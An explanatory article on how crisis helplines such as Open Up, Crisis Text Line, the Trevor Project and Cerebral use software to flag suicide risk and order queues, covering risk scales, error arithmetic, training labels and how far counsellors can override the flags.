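# Automated suicide-risk levels in crisis services and the counsellors who can change them

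## What a suicide-risk dashboard shows and who acts on it

Crisis services give immediate emotional support by telephone, text message or online chat to people in distress, some of whom are thinking about suicide. Some services run software that analyses a conversation as it happens and estimates how urgently the person needs help. The staff member who is answering sees the estimate on screen as a number, a coloured flag or a word such as "high". A suicide-risk dashboard is a screen that shows these estimates together, sometimes with the facts they are based on. Staff decide what to do next, and in some services they can also change the estimate.

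### Crisis services and their staff

Chat has overtaken the telephone at some crisis services. The Dutch service 113 Suicide Prevention held more than 57,000 conversations by chat and more than 35,000 by telephone in 2018, according to *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*. Users value the privacy of chat and its slower pace. But text makes risk harder to judge, because the counsellor hears no tone of voice, waits for each reply and may never learn why a person stopped writing. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, in its guideline *自殺対策における SNS 相談事業ガイドライン* (2026), advises text services to keep telephone and face-to-face help available and to switch to them in an emergency.

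The counsellor who answers may be a volunteer or a professional. Open Up, a 24-hour text service in Hong Kong for people aged 11 to 35, uses both. *The Opportunities and Challenges of the First Three Years of Open Up* (Yip, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reports that volunteers handle about 30% of the caseload and paid staff handle the rest. SafeUT, a text service covering Utah and parts of the neighbouring states, employs clinical social workers, according to *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023). The German service krisenchat recruits volunteers with a background in health or social work.

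Counsellors rarely handle an emergency alone. A senior or clinically trained supervisor oversees their conversations and usually approves emergency action. At krisenchat, counsellors who encounter acute suicidal intentions contact an on-call team of doctors, psychotherapists, psychologists and social workers, which *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* describes as available around the clock. The Japanese ministry recommends that at least two people be on duty, because a counsellor who is talking to someone in the middle of a suicide attempt cannot also telephone the police. At Lifelink, one of the organisations in the ministry's case studies, an emergency decision passes from the counsellor to the supervisor and then to the site manager. At another, the BOND Project, supervisors follow young counsellors' conversations on a management screen and send them advice.

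Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority, inside or outside the service. A referral directs or hands the person over to another service for further help. Active rescue means sending the emergency services to someone whose life seems to be in immediate danger, sometimes without that person's consent. The same flag can prompt a counsellor's next question and draw a supervisor's attention to one conversation among many.

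### The indicators and the Columbia scale

Counsellors and software both judge suicide risk from indicators, usually thoughts of suicide, intent to act on them, a plan, access to the means it requires, a time frame, past attempts, and social support, such as a friend who could stay with the person. Services differ in how they combine these. Crisis Text Line, a US text service, considers risk imminent when a person has suicidal thoughts, a specific plan, access to the means and a time frame of 24 hours or less, according to its article *Embracing AI to Save Lives*. A telephone hotline in Beijing asks much more about background. Its 12-element scale includes severe depression, acute stress, long-term troubles and misuse of alcohol or drugs. Counsellors add up the answers to get a score from 0 to 16, and 8 or more means high risk. The scale takes 10 to 15 minutes to complete, according to *Deep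 Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (2024).

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which many services use, arranges suicidal thoughts in order of severity. Its five items on ideation, the clinical word for such thoughts, run as follows:

1. a wish to be dead;
2. active thoughts of suicide that are not specific;
3. active thoughts that include a method;
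4. active thoughts with some intent to act;
5. active thoughts with a specific plan and intent.

Counsellors at Lebanon's national lifeline record these items during the call, under the supervision of clinical psychologists. Besides "present" and "absent", the lifeline has separate codes for questions that the counsellor did not ask, the questionnaire's logic skipped or the caller did not answer. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) used the records to train and test models on past calls. They grouped the first two items as "at-risk" and the last three as "high risk".

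Answers are often missing. Of 438 calls in the study with at least one item on record, only 280 had all five. If a caller has denied a wish to be dead and nobody has asked about active thoughts, the call's category depends on the missing answer. Ma and colleagues left such calls out because counting a blank as "no" could have biased their models towards missing people at risk. The Beijing hotline gives no score when a caller leaves more than five items unanswered.

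Even when someone answers all five ideation items, the answers don't cover past attempts or social support. Ma and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no questionnaire of this type accurate enough to use on its own, and no good evidence on whether adding one improves a clinician's judgement.

### The parts of a dashboard

Few services publish what their counsellors see, but Open Up has described its interface in words. Its risk module processes the text of the conversation and assigns one of four levels: low, medium, high or crisis. The scoring system covers suicidal thoughts, plan, means, actions, daily functioning, social support and use of health services. The software reassesses the level with each block of conversation, and a red flag appears when the level reaches high or crisis. Counsellors can raise or lower the software's level during the conversation, and either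 change counts as an override.

The screen also has a module that ticks off steps in the service's protocol, such as safety checks and follow-up planning, when it detects related key words. Another suggests standard replies and local resources, which the counsellor may use, change or ignore. The technology behind the flag may have been fairly simple at one stage. In the South China Morning Post's *University of Hong Kong expert using AI to help young people*, the university's Paul Yip described a system that compared the words in a chat with a constantly updated watch list.

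Of the 81,654 sessions that Yip and colleagues report between October 2018 and June 2021, 2.1% were recorded as crisis, 1.5% as high, 14.8% as medium and 81.6% as low. They do not report how often counsellors changed the software's level, or in which direction. Because counsellors assigned and adjusted levels throughout each session, these shares reflect counsellors' judgement as well as the software's output and cannot be used to test either. Of the high and crisis sessions, 85.3% ended at a lower level, but this figure is also based on the recorded levels, not on an independent measure of users' safety.

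Open Up has since become part of Hong Kong's government services and still uses AI tools to identify risk, according to The Standard's *Ceremony marks integration of Jockey Club online youth counselling platform*. The article does not describe the screen, which may have changed since 2021.

Innowell, a platform for youth mental health services rather than a crisis line, displays risk differently. It bases the level on a young person's answers to two questionnaires, one of which is the C-SSRS. *A Digital Approach for Addressing Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors* describes a red triangle that appears next to the person's name when the answers indicate high suicidality. A clinician clears the triangle by logging the action taken, such as a transfer to another service. This records a response to the alert, which is different from correcting the level.

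The table sets out the parts that a dashboard could have, with examples from services and from research.

| Part | What it would tell staff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A number for the message or conversation | SafeUT: a probability of higher risk, which Broadbent and colleagues calculated for past conversations |
| Risk level | An ordered category | Open Up: four levels, in use |
| Supporting phrases | Which words or messages raised the score | Not part of Open Up's published description |
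| Unanswered questions | Which indicators are still unknown | Lebanon: codes in the service's records, though no published screen |
| Uncertainty | How much confidence the estimate deserves | Not part of Open Up's published description |
| History of changes | How the estimate rose or fell | SafeUT: curves that researchers drew after the conversations |
| Override control | Whether staff can change the level | Open Up: in use |
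| Record of action | What staff did about an alert | Innowell: in use, outside crisis lines |

Showing the phrases that support a risk level and the questions still unanswered would help a great deal when a counsellor disagrees with it. If the screen shows only a red flag, the counsellor has to reread the conversation to find out what triggered it. If it also marked the message about a plan and showed that nobody had asked about timing, the counsellor could check that message and ask about timing.

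Published material from Japan and South Korea describes narrower uses. Some Japanese municipalities use a system from the company Ace Child, in which a chatbot questions people when they first make contact. The system then marks cases on screen as highly urgent if they meet set criteria, including suicidal thoughts, child abuse and sexual harm. The description in the ministry's guideline mentions no way to change that rating. South Korea's 109 hotline planned to introduce AI support in November 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Not Missing a Single Call*. The announced functions are cutting the time it takes to write a counselling report from 20 minutes to 5 and analysing past records so that staff can connect people with local help. They do not include a risk level that counsellors can edit.

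### An invented conversation

Suppose a text service uses software like Open Up's, with four risk levels and a red flag for the upper two. A student writes that her exams are going badly and she cannot sleep. The message doesn't mention death or self-harm, and the software gives it a low score. The counsellor, who has another chat open, sees no flag. The score reflects only this one message. Nobody has asked the student about suicide, so every indicator is still unknown.

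The counsellor asks how long this has been going on. The student replies that everyone would be better off with her gone. A keyword list might miss that sentence, while a model that processes whole sentences might raise the level to medium. The counsellor has to find out what "gone" means, and asks her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself.

She says yes, and over the next few messages she adds that she has a plan, pills at home and nobody to call. The software could now detect suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to means and a lack of social support, and would probably raise her level to high or crisis. On the C-SSRS, she would be at the third item at least, because she has a method in mind. Whether she belongs at the fourth or fifth depends on her intent, which she has not stated.

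The counsellor must still ask whether the person in crisis has already taken anything, whether and when she means to act, where she is, whether anyone is nearby, and whether she has tried before. Under Crisis Text Line's criteria, the answer about timing would determine whether the risk is imminent. A careful counsellor would bring in the supervisor before finishing these questions, because an overdose already under way would change the whole response.

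The counsellor might disagree with the software at several points. SafeUT counsellors may be able to see a person's earlier contacts, which the model tested by Broadbent and colleagues did not receive. If our student had described a past attempt in a chat last month, a counsellor who had read that chat might have raised the risk level at her second message, well before the software flagged her.

The counsellor and the model can also disagree late in the conversation. If the student calms down and begins to talk about a television series, the score may fall, but the pills are still in the flat, and a counsellor could reasonably keep the level at crisis until somebody has removed them. Broadbent and colleagues show a similar fictionalised SafeUT conversation, in which the model's estimate dropped as the talk became casual, although the counsellor had rated the case as higher risk. The gap may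 partly arise because SafeUT asks counsellors for one rating of the whole encounter, while the researchers plotted the model's estimate from message to message.

The student might instead find that her flatmate is in the next room, hand over the pills and agree to stay with her. Software that gives heavy weight to the earlier messages could still show a red flag. The counsellor would then have grounds to lower the level, provided that the flatmate really is there.

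Silence is harder to interpret. In the SafeUT examples, the model's estimate rose when a distressed person suddenly stopped replying. Our student may have fallen asleep, lost her connection or swallowed the pills, and the text looks the same in all three cases.

### How many flags are correct

Software that raises a flag needs a threshold, the score at which the flag appears. Sensitivity and specificity are two of the four measures that describe the result. If 30 of 1,000 conversations involve imminent risk, sensitivity of 90% means the software flags 90% of those 30, and specificity of 90% means it correctly leaves 90% of the other 970 unflagged.

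| | Imminent risk | No imminent risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 27 | 97 | 124 |
| No flag | 3 | 873 | 876 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The software catches 27 of the 30 and misses 3. It also raises 97 false alarms, because 10% of 970 is 97. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct:

27 ÷ (27 + 97) = 27 ÷ 124 ≈ 22%

Nearly four flags in five are therefore wrong, although the software is 90% accurate both for people at imminent risk and for those who are not. This happens because imminent risk is rare. A 10% error rate among the 970 people not at imminent risk produces more flags than a 90% success rate among the 30 who are. If 150 of the 1,000 conversations involved imminent risk, the same software would catch 135 and raise 85 false alarms, so about 61% of its flags would be correct. The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive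 value, does not apply from one service to another where imminent risk is more or less common.

The figure of 3% is realistic for the most serious cases, since Open Up's high and crisis levels together made up about 3.5% of its sessions. Suicidal thoughts are far more common among its users. In *Cost–benefit analysis of a 24/7 text-based online emotional support platform*, Yip, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that 41.2% of Open Up's users had thought about hurting or killing themselves in the previous two weeks. That estimate comes from an optional survey that only 37% of users answered, so the true share may differ. Even so, a flag for any mention of such thoughts would appear in a large share of conversations and do little to pick out the few people in immediate danger.

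Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 97%. The software would then catch 21 people and miss 9, six more than before. It would also raise about 29 false alarms, so around 42% of flags would be correct. Which setting is better depends on what happens after a flag. The 97 false alarms at the lower threshold may be tolerable if a flag only prompts a question about safety, but not if each one leads to a police visit.

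False alarms also use up staff time. Open Up's counsellors may handle several chats at once, but in high and crisis cases they give one person their full attention. The service held roughly a hundred sessions a day in mid-2021, so the example's 1,000 conversations would take about ten days and produce about twelve flags a day, nine or ten of them false. A counsellor who dismisses a false alarm quickly loses little time, but dismissing flags quickly also makes it easier to dismiss one of the 27 correct ones.

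The arithmetic depends on knowing which 30 conversations involved imminent risk. To identify them, researchers need a label, which is the judgement or outcome they treat as the correct answer. For live conversations, the label is often the counsellor's own rating. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably determine the true risk in their data. A "miss" in such a study means that the model rated the risk lower than the counsellor did, and the counsellor may have been wrong.

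### Ordering a queue, assessing danger and predicting suicide

People use the phrase "suicide-risk prediction" for three tasks that need different information and lead to different actions.

The software orders the queue before a counsellor joins the conversation. It has only the opening messages or the answers to a few automatic questions, as with Ace Child's chatbot in Japan, and its output affects how long each person waits. A model can order the queue well without measuring anyone's danger precisely, as long as it tends to put the most urgent cases first. Most of its errors delay help, and a delay can be grave when someone has already taken an overdose.

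Assessing present danger continues throughout the conversation. Open Up's risk levels are part of this assessment, as are the questions about pills, timing and company in the invented exchange. The level of danger can change within minutes, and it directly affects whether to call a supervisor or an ambulance. A model for this task has to update its estimate as the person discloses more, because an estimate that was correct at the start is of little use if it stays on the screen after the facts have changed.

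*An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* (2024) attempts to predict what happens after a call has ended, using calls to psychological support hotlines in China. Researchers can learn whether a later suicidal act occurred only through follow-up. Long-term troubles and a past attempt may matter a great deal for such a forecast even if the caller is safe tonight, while a person with no history of suicidal behaviour may be in acute danger after a sudden loss. A high long-term score could support an offer of follow-up care, but a counsellor cannot use it to decide whether to send an ambulance.

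Under the Beijing hotline's procedure, counsellors ideally complete the risk scale before starting crisis intervention. When a caller's suicidal thoughts are already intense, counsellors intervene at once and ask the scale's questions as the call permits.

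## Crisis Text Line: ordering the waiting queue by risk

Crisis Text Line, the US text service, also takes messages through WhatsApp and web chat. Volunteers reply to the people who write in, and paid supervisors monitor the conversations. People asked the service for support more than 1.5 million times in 2025, according to its *Annual Trends*. When more people write in than the volunteers can answer, the rest wait in a queue, and software puts the most urgent first.

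In an interview with Caring Magazine, the service's data chief compared ordering the queue by risk to the way a hospital emergency room treats a bullet wound before a broken leg. When message volume rose fourfold in the two days after the November 2016 US election, the service still answered high-risk texters in 39 seconds on average. The order makes little difference at quiet times, because nobody waits long. It matters most during surges and between midnight and 4 a.m., when the largest number of texters at imminent risk write in.

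### From fifty keywords to neural networks

When the service opened in 2013, its staff listed 50 words, including "die", "cut" and "suicide", that they expected in the first messages of someone at high risk. They chose the words mostly by instinct. A program searched each texter's opening messages for these words, and a single match turned the conversation orange and moved it to the top of the queue. The staff named the system Code Orange V1.

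The word list ranked some texters too high and others too low. A texter who wrote "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" went to the top of the queue because the message contained "suicidal". The message "I am walking towards the bridge" contained none of the 50 listed words, so its sender did not move up. Adding "bridge" to the list would have caught that message, but it would also have flagged messages that mentioned a bridge for other reasons, such as one on the way to school.

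In July 2017 Crisis Text Line described a replacement that learned its words from past conversations. The developers had tried several standard classification methods first. They found that most ready-made tools suited formal language and did not cope well with the way people text, so they built their own. It used pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Here the two things were a word or short phrase in the opening messages and the outcome of the conversation, which was either high risk or not:

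PMI(phrase, outcome) = log₂ [ P(phrase and outcome) ÷ ( P(phrase) × P(outcome) ) ]

P is the share of conversations. If the phrase and the outcome are independent, the fraction equals 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive value means they occur together more often than expected by chance, and a negative value means less often.

The service explained its method but published no counts, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose 500 of 10,000 past conversations were high risk.

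| Word in the opening messages | High risk | Not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ibuprofen" | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| "suicide" | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All conversations | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

"Ibuprofen" appears in 1% of conversations, high risk applies to 5%, and the two coincide in 0.4%:

PMI("ibuprofen", high risk) = log₂ [ 0.004 ÷ (0.01 × 0.05) ] = log₂ 8 = 3

The same calculation for conversations that were not high risk gives log₂ [ 0.006 ÷ (0.01 × 0.95) ], or about −0.7. The model therefore associates "ibuprofen" with high risk. Although only 40 of the 100 conversations containing the word were high risk, that 40% is eight times the usual 5%. "Suicide" has a PMI of only 1 with high risk, because many people use the word when grieving for someone else or asking about a friend. These numbers are invented, but they follow a pattern in the service's real data. Experience Magazine reported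 that "ibuprofen", "Tylenol" and "bridge" were four times more likely than "suicide" to indicate a high-risk situation.

Phrases help with negation. "Suicidal" on its own may indicate high risk while "not suicidal" indicates lower risk, so a model that scores both may classify the depressed texter's message correctly. The method is weak on rare phrases. A phrase that occurred in only one conversation, which happened to be high risk, would get a PMI of about 4.3 in this example, higher than "ibuprofen". The service did not explain how it dealt with rare phrases or how it combined the scores of all the phrases in a message.

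Its examples suggest that the new model was better at both detecting risk and avoiding false alarms. It picked up two texters the keyword list had missed, one who felt like "just driving off the bridge" and another who had swallowed a whole bottle of ibuprofen and regretted it. It also stopped raising the alarm for people whose friends had died by suicide. One of the corrected false alarms is less clear, because the texter was in love with a girl who "wouldn't even care if i died", and a volunteer would still want to ask what the texter meant.

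The third design was an ensemble of deep neural networks, in which several networks each produce an estimate and the system combines them. A neural network can take account of word order and the rest of the sentence, whereas PMI counts phrases. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* introduced the design with a case from 1 December 2017, when an Instagram post had brought in a record number of texters. One texter wrote that they had just taken an overdose of lithium. The software moved the message to the top of the queue, a volunteer replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services located the texter within an hour. The case is good evidence for ordering a queue by urgency but weaker evidence for neural networks, since a keyword list containing "overdose" would also have caught the message.

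All three designs based their estimate on the texter's opening messages (the first three, according to the data chief). The service hoped that a later version would adjust the estimate during the conversation and detect suicide risk 5 to 10 minutes before a volunteer could.

### Reading the published figures

The service gave four main figures for its models. It tested none of them in a published study, and each is its own claim.

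In July 2017, Crisis Text Line reported that the PMI model distinguished texters at imminent risk from others with 90.2% accuracy in a test on more than 45,000 new conversations. Compared with the keyword list, the model reduced false alarms by 52% and the miss rate by 13%.

Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the model classifies correctly, and it can be high for a useless model when few cases are severe. If 10 of 1,000 texters are at imminent risk, a program that never flags anyone is right about the other 990, so its accuracy is 99%. A model with an accuracy of 90.2% makes 98 errors in the same 1,000 conversations. It could catch all ten people and raise 98 false alarms, or miss all ten and raise 88, with the same accuracy.

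How good a result 90.2% is therefore depends on how many of the 45,000 conversations were high risk, which the service did not report. According to an article about the service in the magazine Interconnected, about a quarter of conversations involve suicidal thoughts and fewer than 1% require emergency intervention, though it is unclear whether that is 1% of all conversations or of those with suicidal thoughts. If the test counted a quarter of conversations as high risk, never flagging anyone would score 75%, and the model did much better. If it counted 1%, never flagging anyone would score 99%, which is higher than the model's score, though the model might still be far more useful.

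The changes in errors are more informative, but they are reported without the original error rates. If the keyword list missed 30 of every 100 people at imminent risk and the 13% is a relative reduction, the PMI model missed about 26. Most of the improvement was in false alarms, which still helps people in danger because fewer people wrongly flagged as high-risk are ahead of them in the queue.

The service claimed that its neural networks identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations. This figure measures sensitivity, which avoids the problem with accuracy because it counts only the severe cases, but the service did not report false alarms alongside it. A model that flagged every texter would reach 100% sensitivity and leave the queue in order of arrival. The service also said that it could now answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes, which depends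 on the number of volunteers on shift as well as on the model.

Crisis Text Line gave the 86% figure again in January 2022, in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*. By then the service was drawing on more than 200 million messages, up from 65 million when it first gave the figure. The 2022 statement described no new test, so it is unclear whether the service had measured the model again or repeated the old number.

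### The system in use today

Crisis Text Line still orders its queue by machine. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in April, says the service may use automated processes to help decide the order in which texters reach a volunteer, based on the urgency of the crisis. The Interconnected article, in circulation by December 2025, describes "AI-powered triage" that moves messages suggesting suicidal thoughts or self-harm to the top of the queue. Chief executive Dena Trujillo gave a similar description in the Solutions Journalism Network's *Complete Interview with Dena Trujillo (Crisis Text Line)*, adding that people at imminent risk go to the front "if there happens to be a queue".

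None of these accounts identifies the type of model, the threshold or the current error rates. Crisis Text Line's page on data handling, *Data Philosophy*, does not describe the triage model either. The service may still use its ensemble of neural networks or may have replaced them. It also has not explained whether volunteers now see a score or a colour, or whether anyone can move a texter up the queue by hand.

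Crisis Text Line has since built other models. According to Interconnected, one predicts when a texter is likely to break off the conversation so that a supervisor can step in, and another detects newly mentioned methods of suicide for public-health warnings. The article describes what these models can do but does not state that supervisors use them every day.

For *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, Neville (2025) interviewed Crisis Text Line volunteers who used ChatGPT to proofread their messages or look up advice, and one who pasted in excerpts of real conversations. The organisation's *Code of Conduct* strictly prohibits these uses, as well as asking an outside AI service about its policies.

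### What volunteers ask and how their answers become labels

The software stops ranking a conversation once a volunteer picks it up. The volunteer then asks about the service's criteria for imminent risk in a fixed order: thoughts, plan, means and time frame. The service's 2017 article gives the time frame as 24 hours. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the service's conversations from 2017 to 2022, excluding the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, gives it as 48 hours. A texter who intends to act in 36 hours would be at imminent risk only under the 48-hour limit.

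If the volunteer judges the risk to be high, a supervisor joins. The supervisor considers whether the texter is in immediate danger and whether the two of them can still calm the situation or agree on a safety plan, a set of steps the texter will take to stay safe. If they cannot, the supervisor may call the local emergency services. The privacy policy tells texters that saying "I'm feeling suicidal" does not necessarily lead to such a call. (Rules for active rescue differ between services and come up again with Shout and 988.)

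After each conversation the volunteer fills in a survey, and the answers are used as labels for the triage models. The developers trained the PMI model on the opening messages of texters whom volunteers had later classified as high risk, and the neural networks on all conversations that volunteers had tagged "Suicide". That tag is broader than imminent risk and could cover both someone with a passing thought of death and someone holding a bottle of pills. The service has not explained how a model trained on it distinguishes between the two. If it cannot, it may place a large share of the queue at the top, and the order within that group would mean little.

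The service retrains the model on new survey answers, so the model can learn from changes in the way people write. It can also learn the volunteers' mistakes, especially those they make repeatedly with the same kind of message. Random mistakes matter less because they partly cancel out over thousands of conversations.

Suppose 100 texters open with "I'm just so tired of everything", and 40 of them are thinking about suicide but will admit it only if asked. Volunteers often take the phrase for ordinary exhaustion, so they ask only half of the 100 about suicide. They identify 20 of the 40 and tag those conversations. The other 20 enter the training data as unrelated to suicide. The model then estimates the risk for texters who use the phrase at 20% instead of 40%, and places the next ones who use it lower in the queue than they should be.

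If volunteers also take a low place in the queue as a sign that the case is mild, they may ask even fewer people next time. If they ask a quarter and find 10, the model's estimate falls to 10% at the next retraining. A test would not reveal the problem because it uses the same labels, which count the 30 people nobody asked as cases that the model correctly left unflagged.

A volunteer who sees an orange conversation at the top of the queue will probably ask about suicide straight away and tag any risk they find. Texters with low scores wait longer, and those who give up never speak to a volunteer or receive a survey, so there may be no evidence that their scores were wrong.

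This is a possible mechanism, but nobody has published a measurement of it at Crisis Text Line. It would be much weaker if volunteers asked every texter about suicide, whatever the opening message. Experienced staff could check for it by rereading a random sample of low-ranked conversations without seeing the score or the original tag. They could correct tags that the volunteer got wrong, but they could not know how a texter would have answered a question the volunteer never asked.

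The texter's own view is another possible label. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, a study of a text-message crisis service, used texters' answers to a follow-up question about whether they felt better, the same or worse. Those answers are a reasonable test of whether a conversation helped but a poor test of danger, since a person can feel better and still have a suicide plan.

### Separating suicidal desire from emergency intervention

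Low and colleagues used a stricter label than the "Suicide" tag. They compared two groups of past conversations. In one, the texter had expressed a desire to die by suicide but had no plan, means or time frame. In the other, the texter had all of these, the volunteer and supervisor could not resolve the danger, and the service started an emergency intervention. A supervisor decides whether to intervene, so the label does not depend on one volunteer's survey answer. It still records a staff decision, and an intervention may have been unnecessary.

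The model first compares each clause of the conversation with phrases that clinicians had judged typical of 49 risk factors, such as hopelessness or lethal means. The comparison uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text, so a clause can match a phrase without sharing its exact words. For each risk factor, the model keeps the score of the closest match. It then feeds these scores, along with a few facts such as the number of messages, into a set of decision trees that estimates whether the conversation ended in an intervention.

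The researchers trained the model on 3,500 conversations, half involving suicidal desire alone and half that had led to an intervention, so that it would not simply learn to predict the more common outcome. They tested it on 2,358 others, of which 2,152 involved suicidal desire alone and 206 (9%) had led to an intervention. That 9% is closer to the service's actual intervention rate than the 50% used in training, but still far higher.

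Low and colleagues tested how early the model could recognise serious cases by giving it the first 28, 43 and 64 messages and then the whole conversation. Their main measure summarises the trade-off between sensitivity and positive predictive value across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The model scored about 0.52 after 28 messages and 0.62 on full conversations, and it did about as well with 64 messages as with the full conversation. A random ranking should score the same as the share of serious cases. The paper gives that baseline as 0.22, but only 9% of the test set were serious cases, so it is hard to say how far the model improved on chance.

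Mentions of lethal means contributed most to the predictions, followed by overdoses and other substance use, and then by how much the texter wrote compared with the volunteer. Active suicidal thoughts came eighteenth. Both groups had suicidal thoughts, so mentions of them could do little to tell the groups apart. Mentions of the police and imprisonment came fourth. Some of these may come from conversations in which sending help was already under discussion. In those cases, the model would have used a consequence of the staff's decision as a warning sign.

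The choice of groups also makes the task easier than a supervisor's, because it excludes the conversations in which a supervisor would most want a second opinion. A texter with a plan but no means belongs to neither group, and neither does one who had a plan, means and a time frame but agreed to give their pills to a parent.

The researchers see their model as a possible way to alert supervisors sooner or to give staff a second opinion. They do not claim it is ready for either use, and they suggest weighing the benefits of earlier alerts against the harm that emergency interventions can cause. In its tested form, their model could not replace the triage model, because 28 messages is well into a conversation and the queue must be ordered before the conversation starts.

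Another experiment in the same paper is relevant to the triage figures. The researchers used volunteers' labels to train models to recognise 13 issues, including suicide and bullying, then checked whether each model also recognised the phrases that clinicians considered the most obvious signs of an issue. One model, which used a general-purpose word list, would rank a conversation about a given issue above one about something else 82% of the time on average, but it missed 23% of the obvious phrases. A model can miss a phrase every time with little effect on its score if the phrase is rare in the test conversations, which is a problem for a crisis line when the phrase is an unmistakable statement of intent.

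### The Trevor Project's intake questions

The Trevor Project, a US organisation that works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people, also used a model to order its queue, but it asked for more information first. According to VentureBeat, young people filled in a form before a chat. They could write a few words or sentences about how they felt and choose one of five options for how upset they were. They also had to say whether they had thoughts of suicide and whether they had ever attempted it. Questions about sexual orientation, gender identity and ethnicity were optional. A language model called ALBERT used the responses to assign a risk level in the few minutes before a counsellor joined.

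The two compulsory questions address a weakness of Crisis Text Line's approach, which is that a first message such as "I'm so tired" gives a model very little evidence of risk. Everyone who fills in the form must answer questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts, so less depends on how someone phrases a first message. A young person may still answer "no" on the form and "yes" when a counsellor asks twenty minutes later. The form as described had no question about a plan, means or timing, so a counsellor would still have to establish whether the danger was immediate.

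The organisation had tried other ways of ranking people, many without AI, and found that the model most accurately predicted who had the most urgent need, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI is training counselors to deal with teens in crisis* (2021). Neither article gives a figure for the model's accuracy. The developers said they checked its fairness across sexual orientation, gender identity, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but neither article gives the results.

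It is unclear whether the model is still in use. The detailed descriptions come from its early years, and in a 2025 essay Neville mentions the organisation's work with Google on AI but does not say what became of the intake model.

### Loris.ai and Aselo

A commercial use of the conversations that train the triage model led to a public dispute. Crisis Text Line had founded Loris.ai, a company that sold software to help customer-service staff calm angry or upset customers, and gave it access to conversation data with names, addresses and other identifying details removed. When reporters drew attention to the arrangement in January 2022, the service defended it and cited earlier praise of its data handling from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group. EPIC responded that removing personal details could not resolve the ethical violation, and pointed out that the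 service had once ruled out commercial use with the words "Never ever ever".

The service ended the data sharing within days, as it announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*. Board member danah boyd said she had been wrong to agree to it, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Trujillo (2025) wrote that the service had required Loris.ai to return or delete the data and had made no money from the arrangement.

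In August 2026 the service acquired Aselo, an open-source platform that brings a helpline's calls, texts, chats and social media messages together on one screen. Aselo served 25 helplines in 19 countries, according to the announcement (Crisis Text Line, 2026), which does not mention risk triage. The AI features that Aselo's developer, Tech Matters, describes in *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* are for paperwork. A counsellor can generate a three-paragraph summary of a conversation with one click and then edit it. Tech Matters also tested software that selected the issues discussed in a conversation from the helpline's own list, which at one helpline had 163 entries. It paused those experiments after counsellors explained that they mostly used a few familiar categories.

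## Cerebral and Supportiv: staff review of automated flags

Cerebral is a US company that provides therapy and psychiatric care online. Unlike people who text a crisis line, its patients write about many things, including appointments and prescriptions, and only about one message in 200 suggests a crisis. Support staff read every message, but a patient who wrote about suicide used to wait in the same queue as one who wanted to move an appointment. In 2022 Cerebral began using Crisis Message Detector 1 (CMD-1), software that picks out messages that suggest a possible crisis and sends them straight to specialist staff. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes how CMD-1 works and how it performed in a month of live use. Swaminathan led data science at Cerebral.

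### From a message to contact with the patient

Every ten minutes CMD-1 collects the latest patient messages. A filter passes on only those that contain at least one of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness" and "feel terrible". A statistical model (a logistic regression) then gives a weight to each word or phrase of up to five words in a message, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A phrase counts for more if it is rare in other patients' messages.

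If the probability is above the threshold, the software posts the message in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program, where crisis specialists see it. The post includes the time the message was sent and a link to the patient's medical record. The published description doesn't mention a risk level or score. A specialist reads the message and presses one of two buttons, "appropriately flagged" or "inappropriately flagged". The second button is a simple form of override. The software stores the answers, which the developers can use to measure the model's performance and retrain it.

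The crisis team then contacts the patient directly to assess the immediate danger, and can bring in an emergency contact or local responders, according to Cerebral's *Leveraging Data Science for Rapid Response to Mental Health Crises*. *Reducing Suicidality with a Comprehensive Data-driven safety system*, by Mou, Swaminathan and colleagues, describes the procedure, which predates CMD-1, in more detail. A specialist or the patient's clinician assesses the patient's risk and writes a safety plan, which goes into the medical record and to the patient by chat. If necessary, staff call the emergency contact and then the police. A specialist checks on the patient again within three days. Cerebral can do all this more easily than an anonymous text service can, because Cerebral knows who wrote the message and whom to call.

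### The labels and the cost of a missed crisis

The developers labelled a message as a crisis if it suggested suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence or non-suicidal self-injury. They also included ambiguous messages such as "I need help". The label is much broader than imminent risk, and in practice it means a specialist ought to look at the message.

Crises were so rare that random sampling produced few examples. The developers took 200,000 of the 10 million messages sent between April 2021 and April 2022, kept the patients' messages that matched the filter and removed duplicates, which left 3,969. They labelled 596 of these at random and found only 17 crises. They then used the crisis team's log to find messages that patients had sent in the seven days before a recorded crisis. They labelled 606 messages found this way, and 365 were crises. In a check on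 300 messages, the three labellers agreed on 92.8%, and crisis specialists settled the rest. Together, the two samples contained 1,202 messages, 32% of them crises. The developers trained the model on 721 and tested it on the other 481, then retrained it on all of them before it went live.

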